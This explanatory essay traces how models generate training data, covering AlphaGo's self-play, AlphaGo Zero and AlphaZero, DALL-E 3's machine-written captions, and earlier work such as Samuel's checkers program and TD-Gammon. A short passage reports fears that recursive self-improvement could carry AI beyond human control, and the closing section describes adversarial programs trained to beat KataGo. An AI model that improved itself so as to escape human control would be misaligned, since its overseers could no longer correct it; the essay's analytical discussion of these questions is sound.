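# AlphaGo's self-play and DALL-E 3's synthetic captions as precedents for training data made by models

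## What it means for one model to train another

For most of the history of machine learning, people supplied the data that models learned from by writing text, taking photographs, playing games and attaching labels. Models now produce some of that data. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind described in January 2016, learned partly from games it played against itself. DALL-E 3, the image generator that OpenAI presented in October 2023, learned mostly from picture captions that another model had written. The two work in quite different ways, and the idea of AI systems improving AI systems is much older than either, though people often cite both as early cases of it.

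A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer trains it by repeatedly running the formula on an input, comparing the output with some indication of what would have been better, and nudging the weights in that direction. That indication, called the training signal, may be an example to imitate, a label, a score or a win. The IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro (1995) distinguished two kinds of training signal in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. A "teacher signal" gives the learner the correct output for every input. A reward gives only a number for how good or bad the output was, often at the end of a long sequence, so the learner must also work out which of its actions earned it. A Go student has a teacher signal if she sees the move a master chose in the same position, but only a reward if she finds out some 150 moves later that she has lost.

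A model can supply all or part of the training signal by producing examples, labelling existing ones, or selecting or scoring them. A language teacher who makes up practice sentences for her class is producing examples. A grandmother who writes names and dates on the backs of old family photographs is labelling them. A newspaper editor who chooses twelve letters to print out of two hundred is selecting, and his choices influence what readers learn about the town's opinions even though he writes none of the letters.

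Synthetic data is training data produced by a model instead of recorded from people or the world. It includes invented examples and machine-written labels, but not human writing that a model has selected. The model that provides the training signal is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. The teacher need not be the more capable of the two. It can be an earlier version of the student, or a small model that does one narrow job well. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs, often to get a smaller and cheaper model, which is the use that Fortune (2025) describes.

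Selecting data seems the most modest of these roles, but it can still change the student a good deal. Before training DALL-E 2, the predecessor of DALL-E 3, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of a collection of hundreds of millions. It trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, had people label the doubtful cases, and ran the improved classifiers over the whole collection. The filters removed roughly 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed were harmless. They also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the remaining captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. A test model trained on the filtered pictures produced almost nothing but men for the prompt "a ceo", a stronger skew than in a model trained on the unfiltered set. Giving extra weight to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer brought the frequencies of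 both words back to within about 1% of their original levels.

### Where AlphaGo and DALL-E 3 fit

In self-play, AlphaGo produced the examples and the rules of Go determined their labels. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the program's policy, the network that gives each legal move a probability, by having it play earlier versions of itself. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers then had the improved policy play itself and used 30 million positions, each from a different game, to train a second network to predict the winner. Neither a person nor a model labelled those positions, so the labels could not be wrong about who had won, though the play that led to the result could be poor.

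Popular accounts tend to start the story with self-play. Fortune lists AlphaGo's victory over human players among the successes of a technique in which "AI improves itself through self-play, experimentation, and refining its own thinking", without mentioning that AlphaGo first learned from human games. Silver and colleagues trained the original policy to predict the moves of strong players in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online Go site, and began self-play from a copy of that network. The confusion probably comes from the program's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no data from human games, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* correctly reports.

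DALL-E 3 learned from images that another model had labelled. An image generator trains on pictures paired with text. On the web, that text is usually alt text, the words attached to an image, which may be an advertisement or a joke. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* shows a photograph of a bathtub whose alt text begins "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Betker, Goh and colleagues trained a captioner, a separate model that writes descriptions of images. Its long caption for the same photograph mentions the freestanding white tub, the three pendant lights above it and a potted plant. DALL-E 3 then trained on a mixture of 95% such captions and 5% original ones.

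DALL-E 3 therefore did not curate its own training data, since it neither chose the images nor captioned them. Betker and colleagues applied the captioner to "every image" in the dataset and report no step in which a model selected the images most worth learning from. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company did filter the most explicit sexual and violent images and some hate symbols out of the training data, using an extension of its DALL-E 2 filters. But separate classifiers, not DALL-E 3, did this filtering, and its purpose was safety.

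The two cases divide the work in nearly opposite ways. AlphaGo generated its own games, and the fixed rules of Go determined who won. DALL-E 3's images came from public and licensed sources, and a model wrote captions for them. Nothing comparable to the rules of Go was available to identify incorrect captions.

### Self-play before AlphaGo

Programs have learned by playing against themselves since at least the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program for an IBM computer that judged a board by a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces or the freedom to move. To adjust the weights, Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after each of its moves, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When a game ended, a neutral part of the program decided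 which player had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark. Usually after three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a deliberately crude change meant to help when Alpha was stuck.

Samuel also saw a problem that any system teaching itself faces. Alpha needed to measure how well it was playing during the game, but its only measure was the scoring formula it was trying to improve. Samuel dealt with this by having the program look ahead. A score computed several moves ahead is more reliable than one computed from the current position, even when the same imperfect formula produces both, so Alpha used the later score as a training target and changed its weights to bring the present score closer to it.

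Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn to beat him after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. But he had supplied the 38 features from which the program drew 16 at a time, and he had set by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of that rule, he noted, the program would have learned to play an increasingly good game of give-away checkers.

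TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, replaced the hand-built formula with a neural network that estimated the likely result from any position. The network began with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and its early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After each move, the training procedure corrected the network in proportion to the difference between its new estimate and its previous one. It also applied the correction to earlier estimates, with less weight the further back they were. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the new estimate, so information about who had won passed back from the last positions to the first.

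Tesauro could compare self-play directly with learning from people because he had earlier built Neurogammon, a network trained on recorded expert games. In the 1992 paper *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, he found that networks starting from no knowledge surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of human expert data. The best network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Adding the features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon made the program much stronger than Neurogammon. In late 1991 the first full version lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players, and a later one lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Self-play from no knowledge had therefore worked more than twenty years before AlphaGo, although the strongest versions also relied on human-designed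 features. Tesauro acknowledged in IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* that games offer "closed or trivial problems".

### Machine-written captions before DALL-E 3

Synthetic captions have a shorter history, mostly in the two years before DALL-E 3. *BLIP* (Bootstrapping Language-Image Pre-training), a 2022 method, generated synthetic captions for images and filtered out the noisy ones, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). In June 2022, Yu, Xu and colleagues presented Parti, an image generator with up to 20 billion weights, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*. In the abstract, they attribute its quality to scale and don't mention captions. Betker and colleagues nevertheless name Parti as an earlier image generator that trained on synthetic data, and they say the practice is "not a new concept".

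LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, went further in September 2022 and released 600 million machine-written captions for web images. For *LAION COCO*, Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022) had a BLIP model write 40 captions for each picture. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, selected the best five, a second version chose one of those, and a small language model tidied the grammar. One picture that came with the words "sheeple family" received the caption "A cartoon drawing of sheep watching TV with their babies."

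Human raters gave these captions an average of 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for captions written by people. When raters saw only machine captions, they judged 47.5% of them to be written by people. One caption mistakenly said an older man was "having a heart attack", which Schuhmann and colleagues attributed to the model's limited understanding of the world. The ratings measured how the captions read to people, so they don't show whether a model would learn more from them.

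By July 2023, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) had compared generating new captions with filtering out bad ones. Filtering was the usual remedy for bad web captions, but it discards the images too, which reduces their variety. They instead mixed original and generated captions. Starting from 128 million image-text pairs, they beat the best filtering method of DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, by 2% on the image-recognition test ImageNet and by 4% on average over 38 tasks. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* cites work from 2023 in which the gain from synthetic captions levelled off at large scale, because generated captions are less varied than web text. In DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues claimed as new only a captioner that wrote in unusual detail and measurements of the effect on image generators, not the use of synthetic captions itself.

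### Better data and better methods

Self-play and recaptioning, which replaces a dataset's captions with machine-written ones, both improve the data a model learns from, but neither changes the method of building models. DeepMind's researchers chose the shape of AlphaGo's networks, the search procedure and the rule for updating the weights, and self-play changed none of these. OpenAI's researchers decided what a good caption should mention and how many of the original captions to keep. A system that improved the method would change decisions like these. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an attempt at this, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and keeps a growing library of variants to improve at programming tasks.

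Writers often confuse a program that improves by training on its own output with one that improves its own design. Scientific American cites AlphaGo Zero to make plausible the old idea of a machine that rewrites itself, with each version better at producing the next. AlphaGo Zero did get better at Go by playing itself, but a stronger Go player is no better at designing Go programs. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Samuel's checkers program regularly replaced features in its own scoring formula, which is a small change of method, though it could choose only from a list he had written. He wanted it to invent its own features but reported that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do that.

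The best-known collection of such cases is Woodside (2023), *Examples of AI Improving AI*, a table compiled for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which had 39 entries by October 2023. In one entry, a language model generates and filters data on which a stronger model then trains, much as in the cases above. In another, GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, searches for better network designs, which is work on the method. Others use a language model to write better prompts, or to criticise and revise its own answers, and need not involve any training. Woodside also mentions AI that designs circuits for the chips on which models run, and notes that some people fear such "recursive self-improvement" could, at scale, carry AI beyond human control. The table gives each entry's date, authors and affiliations but does not sort the entries by what the AI improved. That distinction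 matters considerably to the fear Woodside describes, because a better network design can be used in the next system that searches for designs, whereas better captions improve DALL-E 3, which does not write captions.

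## How AlphaGo learned from its own games

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, the post that announced the program, described two neural networks that reduce the search. The policy network narrows it to the more promising moves, and the value network predicts the winner from a position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. DeepMind trained these networks in three stages, the first using human games.

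### Imitating human players

The human games came from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server, where a higher dan means a stronger player. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 of these games and paired each position with the move the player chose. They set aside a million positions for testing and trained the network on the remaining 28.4 million, using all eight rotations and reflections of each board.

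The policy network has 13 layers. Its input is a stack of 48 grids, each recording one kind of fact about every point on the board, such as whether it holds one of the player's own stones. Its output is a probability for each legal move. If σ stands for the network's weights and p(a|s) for the probability it gives to move a in position s, each training step changed the weights by

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

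where a is the move the human played. The right-hand side is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the (logarithm of the) probability of that move the fastest. Training took 340 million such steps, each averaged over 16 positions, and kept 50 graphics processors (GPUs) busy for about three weeks.

The most accurate network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. The researchers averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, which took 55.3 milliseconds per position. In its matches, AlphaGo used a smaller network that took 4.8 milliseconds and predicted 55.4% of the moves correctly. When the two networks chose moves directly, the slower one won 69% of the games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5%, because the search had time to examine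 fewer positions.

The researchers also trained a much cruder policy on 8 million human positions from Tygem, another Go server. It uses only small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move, and it predicted 24.2% of human moves. But it chooses a move in only 2 microseconds, so AlphaGo can use it to play out whole games while searching for its next move.

### Playing earlier versions of itself

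A network that predicts human moves well will also reproduce human mistakes. The second stage of training therefore replaced the goal of matching a person's move with the goal of winning. The researchers had a copy of the imitation policy play complete games and scored each game by the rules. They then went back through the moves and changed the copy's weights, ρ, by

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here a is the move the program itself played, and z is +1 if the player who made it won and −1 if that player lost. Apart from z, the formula is the same as the one for imitation. The update makes the winner's moves more likely in similar positions and the loser's less likely. This method is called policy-gradient learning because it follows the gradient of the policy's expected result, which is the direction of steepest improvement.

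The formula weights every move by the game's final result, so if the policy plays a terrible move on turn 40 and still wins, the update encourages that move as much as the good ones. The method works only because bad moves turn up more often on the losing side, so the errors tend to cancel over many games. To reduce the noise, Silver and colleagues ran the whole training sequence twice. On the second run, they subtracted the forecast of the first run's value network from z. If the forecast was +0.8, a win counted for only 0.2 and a loss for −1.8, so the policy learned little from results that were already expected. They report that this gave a small boost.

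The program drew each opponent at random from a pool of its earlier versions. The researchers added the current version to the pool after every 500 batches of games, or about 20 times in total. Training ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, a total of 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 GPUs. DeepMind's popular accounts give lower numbers. Silver and Hassabis wrote of "thousands of games", and Hassabis (2026) wrote of hundreds of thousands in *From games to biology and beyond*.

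The pool of earlier versions was meant to keep the policy from overfitting to its current self by learning tricks that work against only one opponent. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic interpretation of game-playing programs, explains that the result of a game depends on both players' strategies, so a policy that beats its predecessor isn't necessarily stronger against anyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who trains against someone who always throws rock will learn to always throw paper, and will then lose to anyone who throws scissors. Playing opponents from several stages of training makes such narrow habits less useful. But these opponents all descend from one network, so the pool doesn't prepare the policy for a style of play that none of them has.

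After a day of self-play, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move, while the new policy chose its moves without looking ahead.

An earlier network, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi, and much of the rise from there to 85% came from better imitation of people, before self-play began. AlphaGo's own imitation policy, also playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi in the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran among Go programs. Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move in that tournament, so the conditions weren't identical, but the longer thinking time should if anything have made it harder to beat. Silver and colleagues compare the 85% with the 11%, and Plaat (2026),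 in the textbook *Learning to Play*, uses the same two figures as evidence that self-play was important, but the difference between them also includes the gain from better imitation.

### One position from each game

Training a value network requires positions labelled with game results. The KGS games supplied both, so Silver and colleagues tried them first. The network's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its prediction and the actual result, was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen. A gap that wide means the network had largely memorised its training games.

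The cause is that successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and all carry the same result. A KGS game contributed about 180 positions on average, so the 29.4 million positions contained only 160,000 separate results. A network can therefore lower its error by memorising each game's result, without learning what makes a position good.

Taking a single position from each human game would have removed the repetition but left only 160,000 examples, which is few for a game as large as Go. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) estimated that a value network for the board game Hex needs more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting, and their board had only 81 cells, compared with Go's 361 points. Self-play removed this limit by supplying more than 30 million games. Trained on one position from each, the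 value network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions.

The closeness of those two numbers shows that the memorising had stopped. The fall from 0.37 to 0.234 is weaker evidence, because 0.37 was measured on human games and 0.234 on self-play games, and the results of human games may be harder to predict. Self-play was not the only possible remedy. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later avoided the problem on the same KGS data by training a single network to predict both moves and results, with a low weight on the results.

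A policy playing itself tends to repeat the same openings, and thirty million similar games would be of little use. Silver and colleagues therefore produced each game in three phases. They drew a random number U between 1 and 450 and had the imitation policy, whose moves are more varied, play the first U − 1 moves. The program then chose move U at random from the legal moves. After that, the self-play policy played both sides until the game ended. From each game, the dataset included only the position immediately after the random move and the game's result.

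Suppose U is 94. The imitation policy plays the first 93 moves, producing a fairly ordinary, human-looking middle game. White's move 94 is chosen at random and puts a stone on the edge of the board, where it accomplishes nothing. The self-play policy takes over at move 95, and about 150 moves later Black wins. The program adds the position after move 94 to the dataset, with the label +1 because the player to move, Black, went on to win. It discards every other position in the game.

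The random move yields positions that no sensible player would reach. They are probably still useful, because a program that looks ahead has to judge the consequences of bad moves as well as good ones. The random move doesn't bias the label, because it comes before the recorded position and the self-play policy chooses every move after that. The result is therefore a fair sample of how the game ends when that policy plays both sides from the recorded position. The value network learns the average of such results. This average can differ from the result of perfect play, so the researchers used their strongest policy to bring the two closer together.

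Training the value network took another week on 50 GPUs. AlphaGo could also have judged a position by having the self-play policy play many games from it and averaging the results. A single calculation by the value network was nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation.

DeepMind changed this stage for the version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the researchers replaced the games played by the policy alone with fast games played by the full program, including its search, and repeated the procedure several times. Each value network could then help produce the games used to train the next one.

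### How the search used the networks

During a match, AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running many simulations, each of which follows one path down the tree. At every position along the path, the program selects the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation the move has received so far. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but haven't had much attention:

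u ∝ P / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the imitation policy gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If one move has a probability of 50% and another 10%, the first starts with a bonus five times as large. After four visits to the first move, the two bonuses are equal, and the search tries the second next unless the first has a better average evaluation.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the value network predicts the outcome from that position, and the fast pattern-based policy plays the game out to a win or a loss, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight and uses the score to update Q for every move on the path. Once the search has tried a move often enough (the threshold started at 40 visits), the resulting position joins the tree, and the imitation policy supplies probabilities for the replies. When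 time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may be high because of a few lucky simulations.

### What the program achieved

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine at five seconds per move. It also won most games in which its opponents got four free moves at the start, including 77% against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, the two strongest commercial programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

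Silver and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. They rated these versions on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A player rated 230 points higher is expected to win about 79% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
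| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Imitation policy alone, no search | 1,517 |

The version of AlphaGo without the value network used nothing from self-play. Its move probabilities and rollouts both relied on policies trained on human games. It still won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone and 98% against Zen, so DeepMind could have overtaken every other Go program by combining search with good imitation of people. Adding the value network raised AlphaGo's rating by 474 Elo points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. Without the value network, AlphaGo would have been rated almost 500 points below Fan Hui. More hardware alone would probably not have closed that gap, since moving from one machine to many added only 250 points.

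### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

The search took its move probabilities from the imitation policy, even though the self-play policy beat it in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues had tried both and found that AlphaGo played better with the imitation policy. The self-play policy therefore did not choose or suggest any moves against Fan Hui. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes it as just an intermediary for training the value network. The book also calls it the weaker of the two policies, but it was weaker only when used inside the search.

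Silver and colleagues' explanation is that "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training optimises for the single best one. The formula for the bonus shows why this could matter. Suppose the self-play policy gives its favourite move a probability of 98% and an alternative 0.1%. The search would have to visit the favourite about 980 times before its bonus fell to the level of the alternative's, so the search may miss the alternative even if it is the better move. A good second choice doesn't help a policy that plays without search, and training that rewards only wins does little to preserve one. Human players disagree about the best move, so a network that imitates all of them has to spread its probabilities more widely.

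Anthony and colleagues make a similar argument about Hex. A network that guides a search needs to judge all the available moves, including ones the current player would never choose. They trained one network to predict only the move that a tree search selected and another to predict how often the search had visited each move. The two were almost equally good at predicting the selected move, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. This fits their argument but doesn't really test it, because they measured the difference with the networks playing without a search.

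The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues qualify it with "presumably" and report no experiment that isolates the cause. One could test it by flattening the self-play policy's probabilities, without changing how it ranks moves, and seeing whether it then guides the search as well as the imitation policy does. Plaat finds the result surprising and thinks more work is needed to understand it.

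For the value network, by contrast, Silver and colleagues found that training on the self-play policy's games made AlphaGo stronger than training on the imitation policy's games. Variety matters less than strength here, since a stronger player is more likely to win from a winning position, which gives that position the right label. The finished program used self-play to improve how it evaluated positions, but it still imitated people when choosing which moves to consider.

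### What people, models and rules supplied

The inputs to AlphaGo's training and play fall into three groups according to where they came from.

| Human-made | Model-made | Rule-given |
|---|---|---|
| 29.4 million KGS positions with the moves played | 1.28 million games against earlier versions | Which moves are legal |
| 8 million Tygem positions for the rollout policy | More than 30 million positions for the value network | Captures and changes to the board |
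| Pattern templates and tactical features | Forecasts subtracted from z in the second training run | The winner of each finished game |
| Network design and search settings | Move probabilities and evaluations during play | |

Some of the inputs are hard to classify as either rules or human knowledge. Silver and colleagues write that the grids fed to the networks come directly from the rules. Most record facts that anyone could work out from the rules, such as how many stones a move would capture, but people chose which facts to record. Three of the grids also contain Go knowledge. Two mark whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a chase in which one player threatens the same group of stones again and again across the board. The third excludes moves that fill in the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Google DeepMind (2017) later acknowledged "a small number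 of hand-engineered features" in these early versions. A network given only the stones and how recently each had appeared predicted human moves almost as well as the match network, at 54.7% against 55.4%, but won only 30% of the games the two played against each other without search.

The value network's examples also depended on human play more than the table suggests. The opening moves of every game came from a policy trained on KGS players' games, and the policy that finished the games had started as a copy of it. AlphaGo Zero later generated its training data without relying on human play.

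## How AlphaGo Zero did without human games, and what self-play missed

In October 2017, Silver and colleagues published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights instead of weights trained on human games. It searched before every move of its training games and learned from what the search found, which the 2016 program's self-play policy did not do.

### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network instead of separate policy and value networks. For any position s, the network outputs a probability for each move, written p, and a number v between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The search uses both outputs much as the 2016 program did, but it plays no rollouts and evaluates the positions it reaches with v alone.

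After 1,600 simulations, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. Each move's share of the visits gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p. This is because the search has followed the consequences of the promising moves and shifted its visits away from those that turned out badly. Training then adjusts the network to bring p closer to π.

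The program plays a complete game against itself and stores each position together with its search probabilities π. When the game ends, the program adds the result z, again +1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move. The training procedure draws positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

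The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. The term −π·log p multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability by that move's share of the visits, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often, and smallest when p and π are equal. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by c, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001. This penalty discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

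The improved network then guides new searches, which produce better games to learn from. Using look-ahead to create a training target goes back to Samuel's checkers program, which learned only how to score positions. AlphaGo Zero also learns which moves are worth considering.

The result z ties the training loop to the rules of Go. At the start, the network's forecasts are meaningless, so the search has almost no useful information except from the few simulations that reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the true score. That information therefore has to spread backwards from finished games to earlier positions, as it did in TD-Gammon.

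### A worked example

Suppose it is Black's turn at move 13, and only three moves, A, B and C, are worth considering. The network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and forecasts a result of 0.2, a slight advantage for Black. The search then visits A 1,200 times, B 300 times and C 100 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives the targets 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. With natural logarithms, the policy term of the loss is

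−(0.75 log 0.4 + 0.1875 log 0.4 + 0.0625 log 0.2) ≈ 0.69 + 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.96

If the network matched the targets exactly, the term would fall to about 0.70 but no lower, because the search divided its visits among three moves. Training can therefore remove only the remaining 0.26. It does so by raising the probability of A, which is 0.35 below its target, and lowering those of B and C, which are about 0.21 and 0.14 above theirs. If Black wins, the forecast's error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the forecast for similar positions. If Black loses, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast.

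The network had rated A and B equally, but the search ranked A higher, perhaps because B loses a few stones six moves later. After enough examples like this one, the network will rate A higher before any search, and later searches can use their simulations to explore what happens after A.

AlphaGo Zero gives each position its own target, which is a more precise training signal than the 2016 policy got from self-play. Training therefore does not reinforce a blunder in a won game, as long as the search rates the move as a blunder.

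To vary the openings, AlphaGo Zero picks each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random in proportion to its visits, so it would play B in 3 out of 16 such games. From move 31 on, it plays the most visited move. Before each search, it also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that any legal move has some chance of being explored further.

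### Which networks could generate games

The training procedure saved a new version of the network every 1,000 steps. A new version can be worse than the one before, and if it generates the next games, later versions will learn from poorer play. To guard against this, Silver and colleagues had each new version play 400 games against the current best. It had to win more than 55% of them before it could generate training games.

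The 55% threshold, or 220 wins in 400 games, is two standard deviations above an even score. If two networks are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning any game, so the expected number of wins is 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. A network that is only as strong as the current best will win more than 220 games about 2% of the time, and one that would win 45% of games in the long run will almost never do so.

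The gate also rejects most small improvements. A network that would win 52% of games in the long run has only about a one in ten chance of passing. This does little harm, since another candidate arrives 1,000 training steps later and small gains add up.

Once a network passed the gate, it played 25,000 games per round, and nothing checked those games individually. The gate also compared each candidate only with the program's own best version. If both had the same weakness and neither could exploit it, the score would not reveal it.

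### What the two runs achieved

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues describe the program's play after 3 hours as greedy for captures, like a human beginner's. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups live and which die. It also found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some new ones more often. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things people learn.

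After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, the two played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days, producing 29 million games. The resulting program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, almost as high as the 2015 version with a search running on 176 GPUs. Adding the search raised the new program's rating by 2,130 points, so after 29 million games the network could still learn a great deal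 from the search.

These games took a lot of computation to generate, whereas human players had supplied the KGS games for free. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the three-day run alone required more than a trillion simulations.

### The comparison with human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, with the same architecture as the three-day network, on the KGS games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in games between professionals, while the self-play network predicted 49.0%. But when each network guided a search, the self-play player overtook the one trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

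The self-play network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the matching network trained on human games. It had never seen a human game, so it must have learned something about Go positions that also holds for other players. It was worse only at predicting a person's next move, which is a different skill from playing well.

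This comparison is good evidence that the self-play data was better than the KGS data for training a strong player, but it doesn't isolate the reason. AlphaGo Zero had about 30 times as many games to learn from. Its targets could spread probability over several moves, while each KGS position supplied only the move a person had played. The twin also trained with only a hundredth of the usual weight on game results. A much larger collection of stronger human games might have narrowed the gap, but those games couldn't have become stronger as the network improved.

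AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. Master also had hand-designed input features and rollouts, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it does show that they weren't necessary to play better than Master.

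### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they built into AlphaGo Zero. They gave the program the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board and the rules for scoring a finished game. It scored its training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring written so that a computer can apply it to any final position. Human players usually stop earlier and agree on which stones are dead. The researchers also ended any game that reached 722 moves.

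The network's input was a 19 by 19 grid showing the stones in the current position and the previous seven. It needed this history because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The researchers again used all eight rotations and reflections of each training position. Unlike the 2016 program, AlphaGo Zero had no information about ladders and no rule against filling its own eyes.

People also designed the network, and its design greatly affected how well the program played. The researchers trained four designs on the same collection of self-play games. Replacing the older kind of layers with residual blocks, which came from image recognition and each add a correction to their input, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Since all four designs learned from identical data, these gains came from human choices about the network.

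### Chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The researchers trained a separate network for each game with the same settings, except that they adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves. They no longer rotated or reflected positions, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Chess and shogi games can also end in draws, which they scored as 0.

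In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 TPUs were generating its games during that time.

AlphaZero also dropped the evaluator. The latest network always generated the next games, whether or not it had beaten its predecessor. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Self-play could evidently make steady progress without the evaluator, though the result doesn't prove that the evaluator was useless, because AlphaZero also trained on larger batches of positions and used far more hardware to generate games.

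### An opponent that wins by playing badly

KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

The researchers called these programs adversaries. An adversary starts from random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves. When its search looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights. An adversary would lose every game at first, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. Later they also gave KataGo more time to search.

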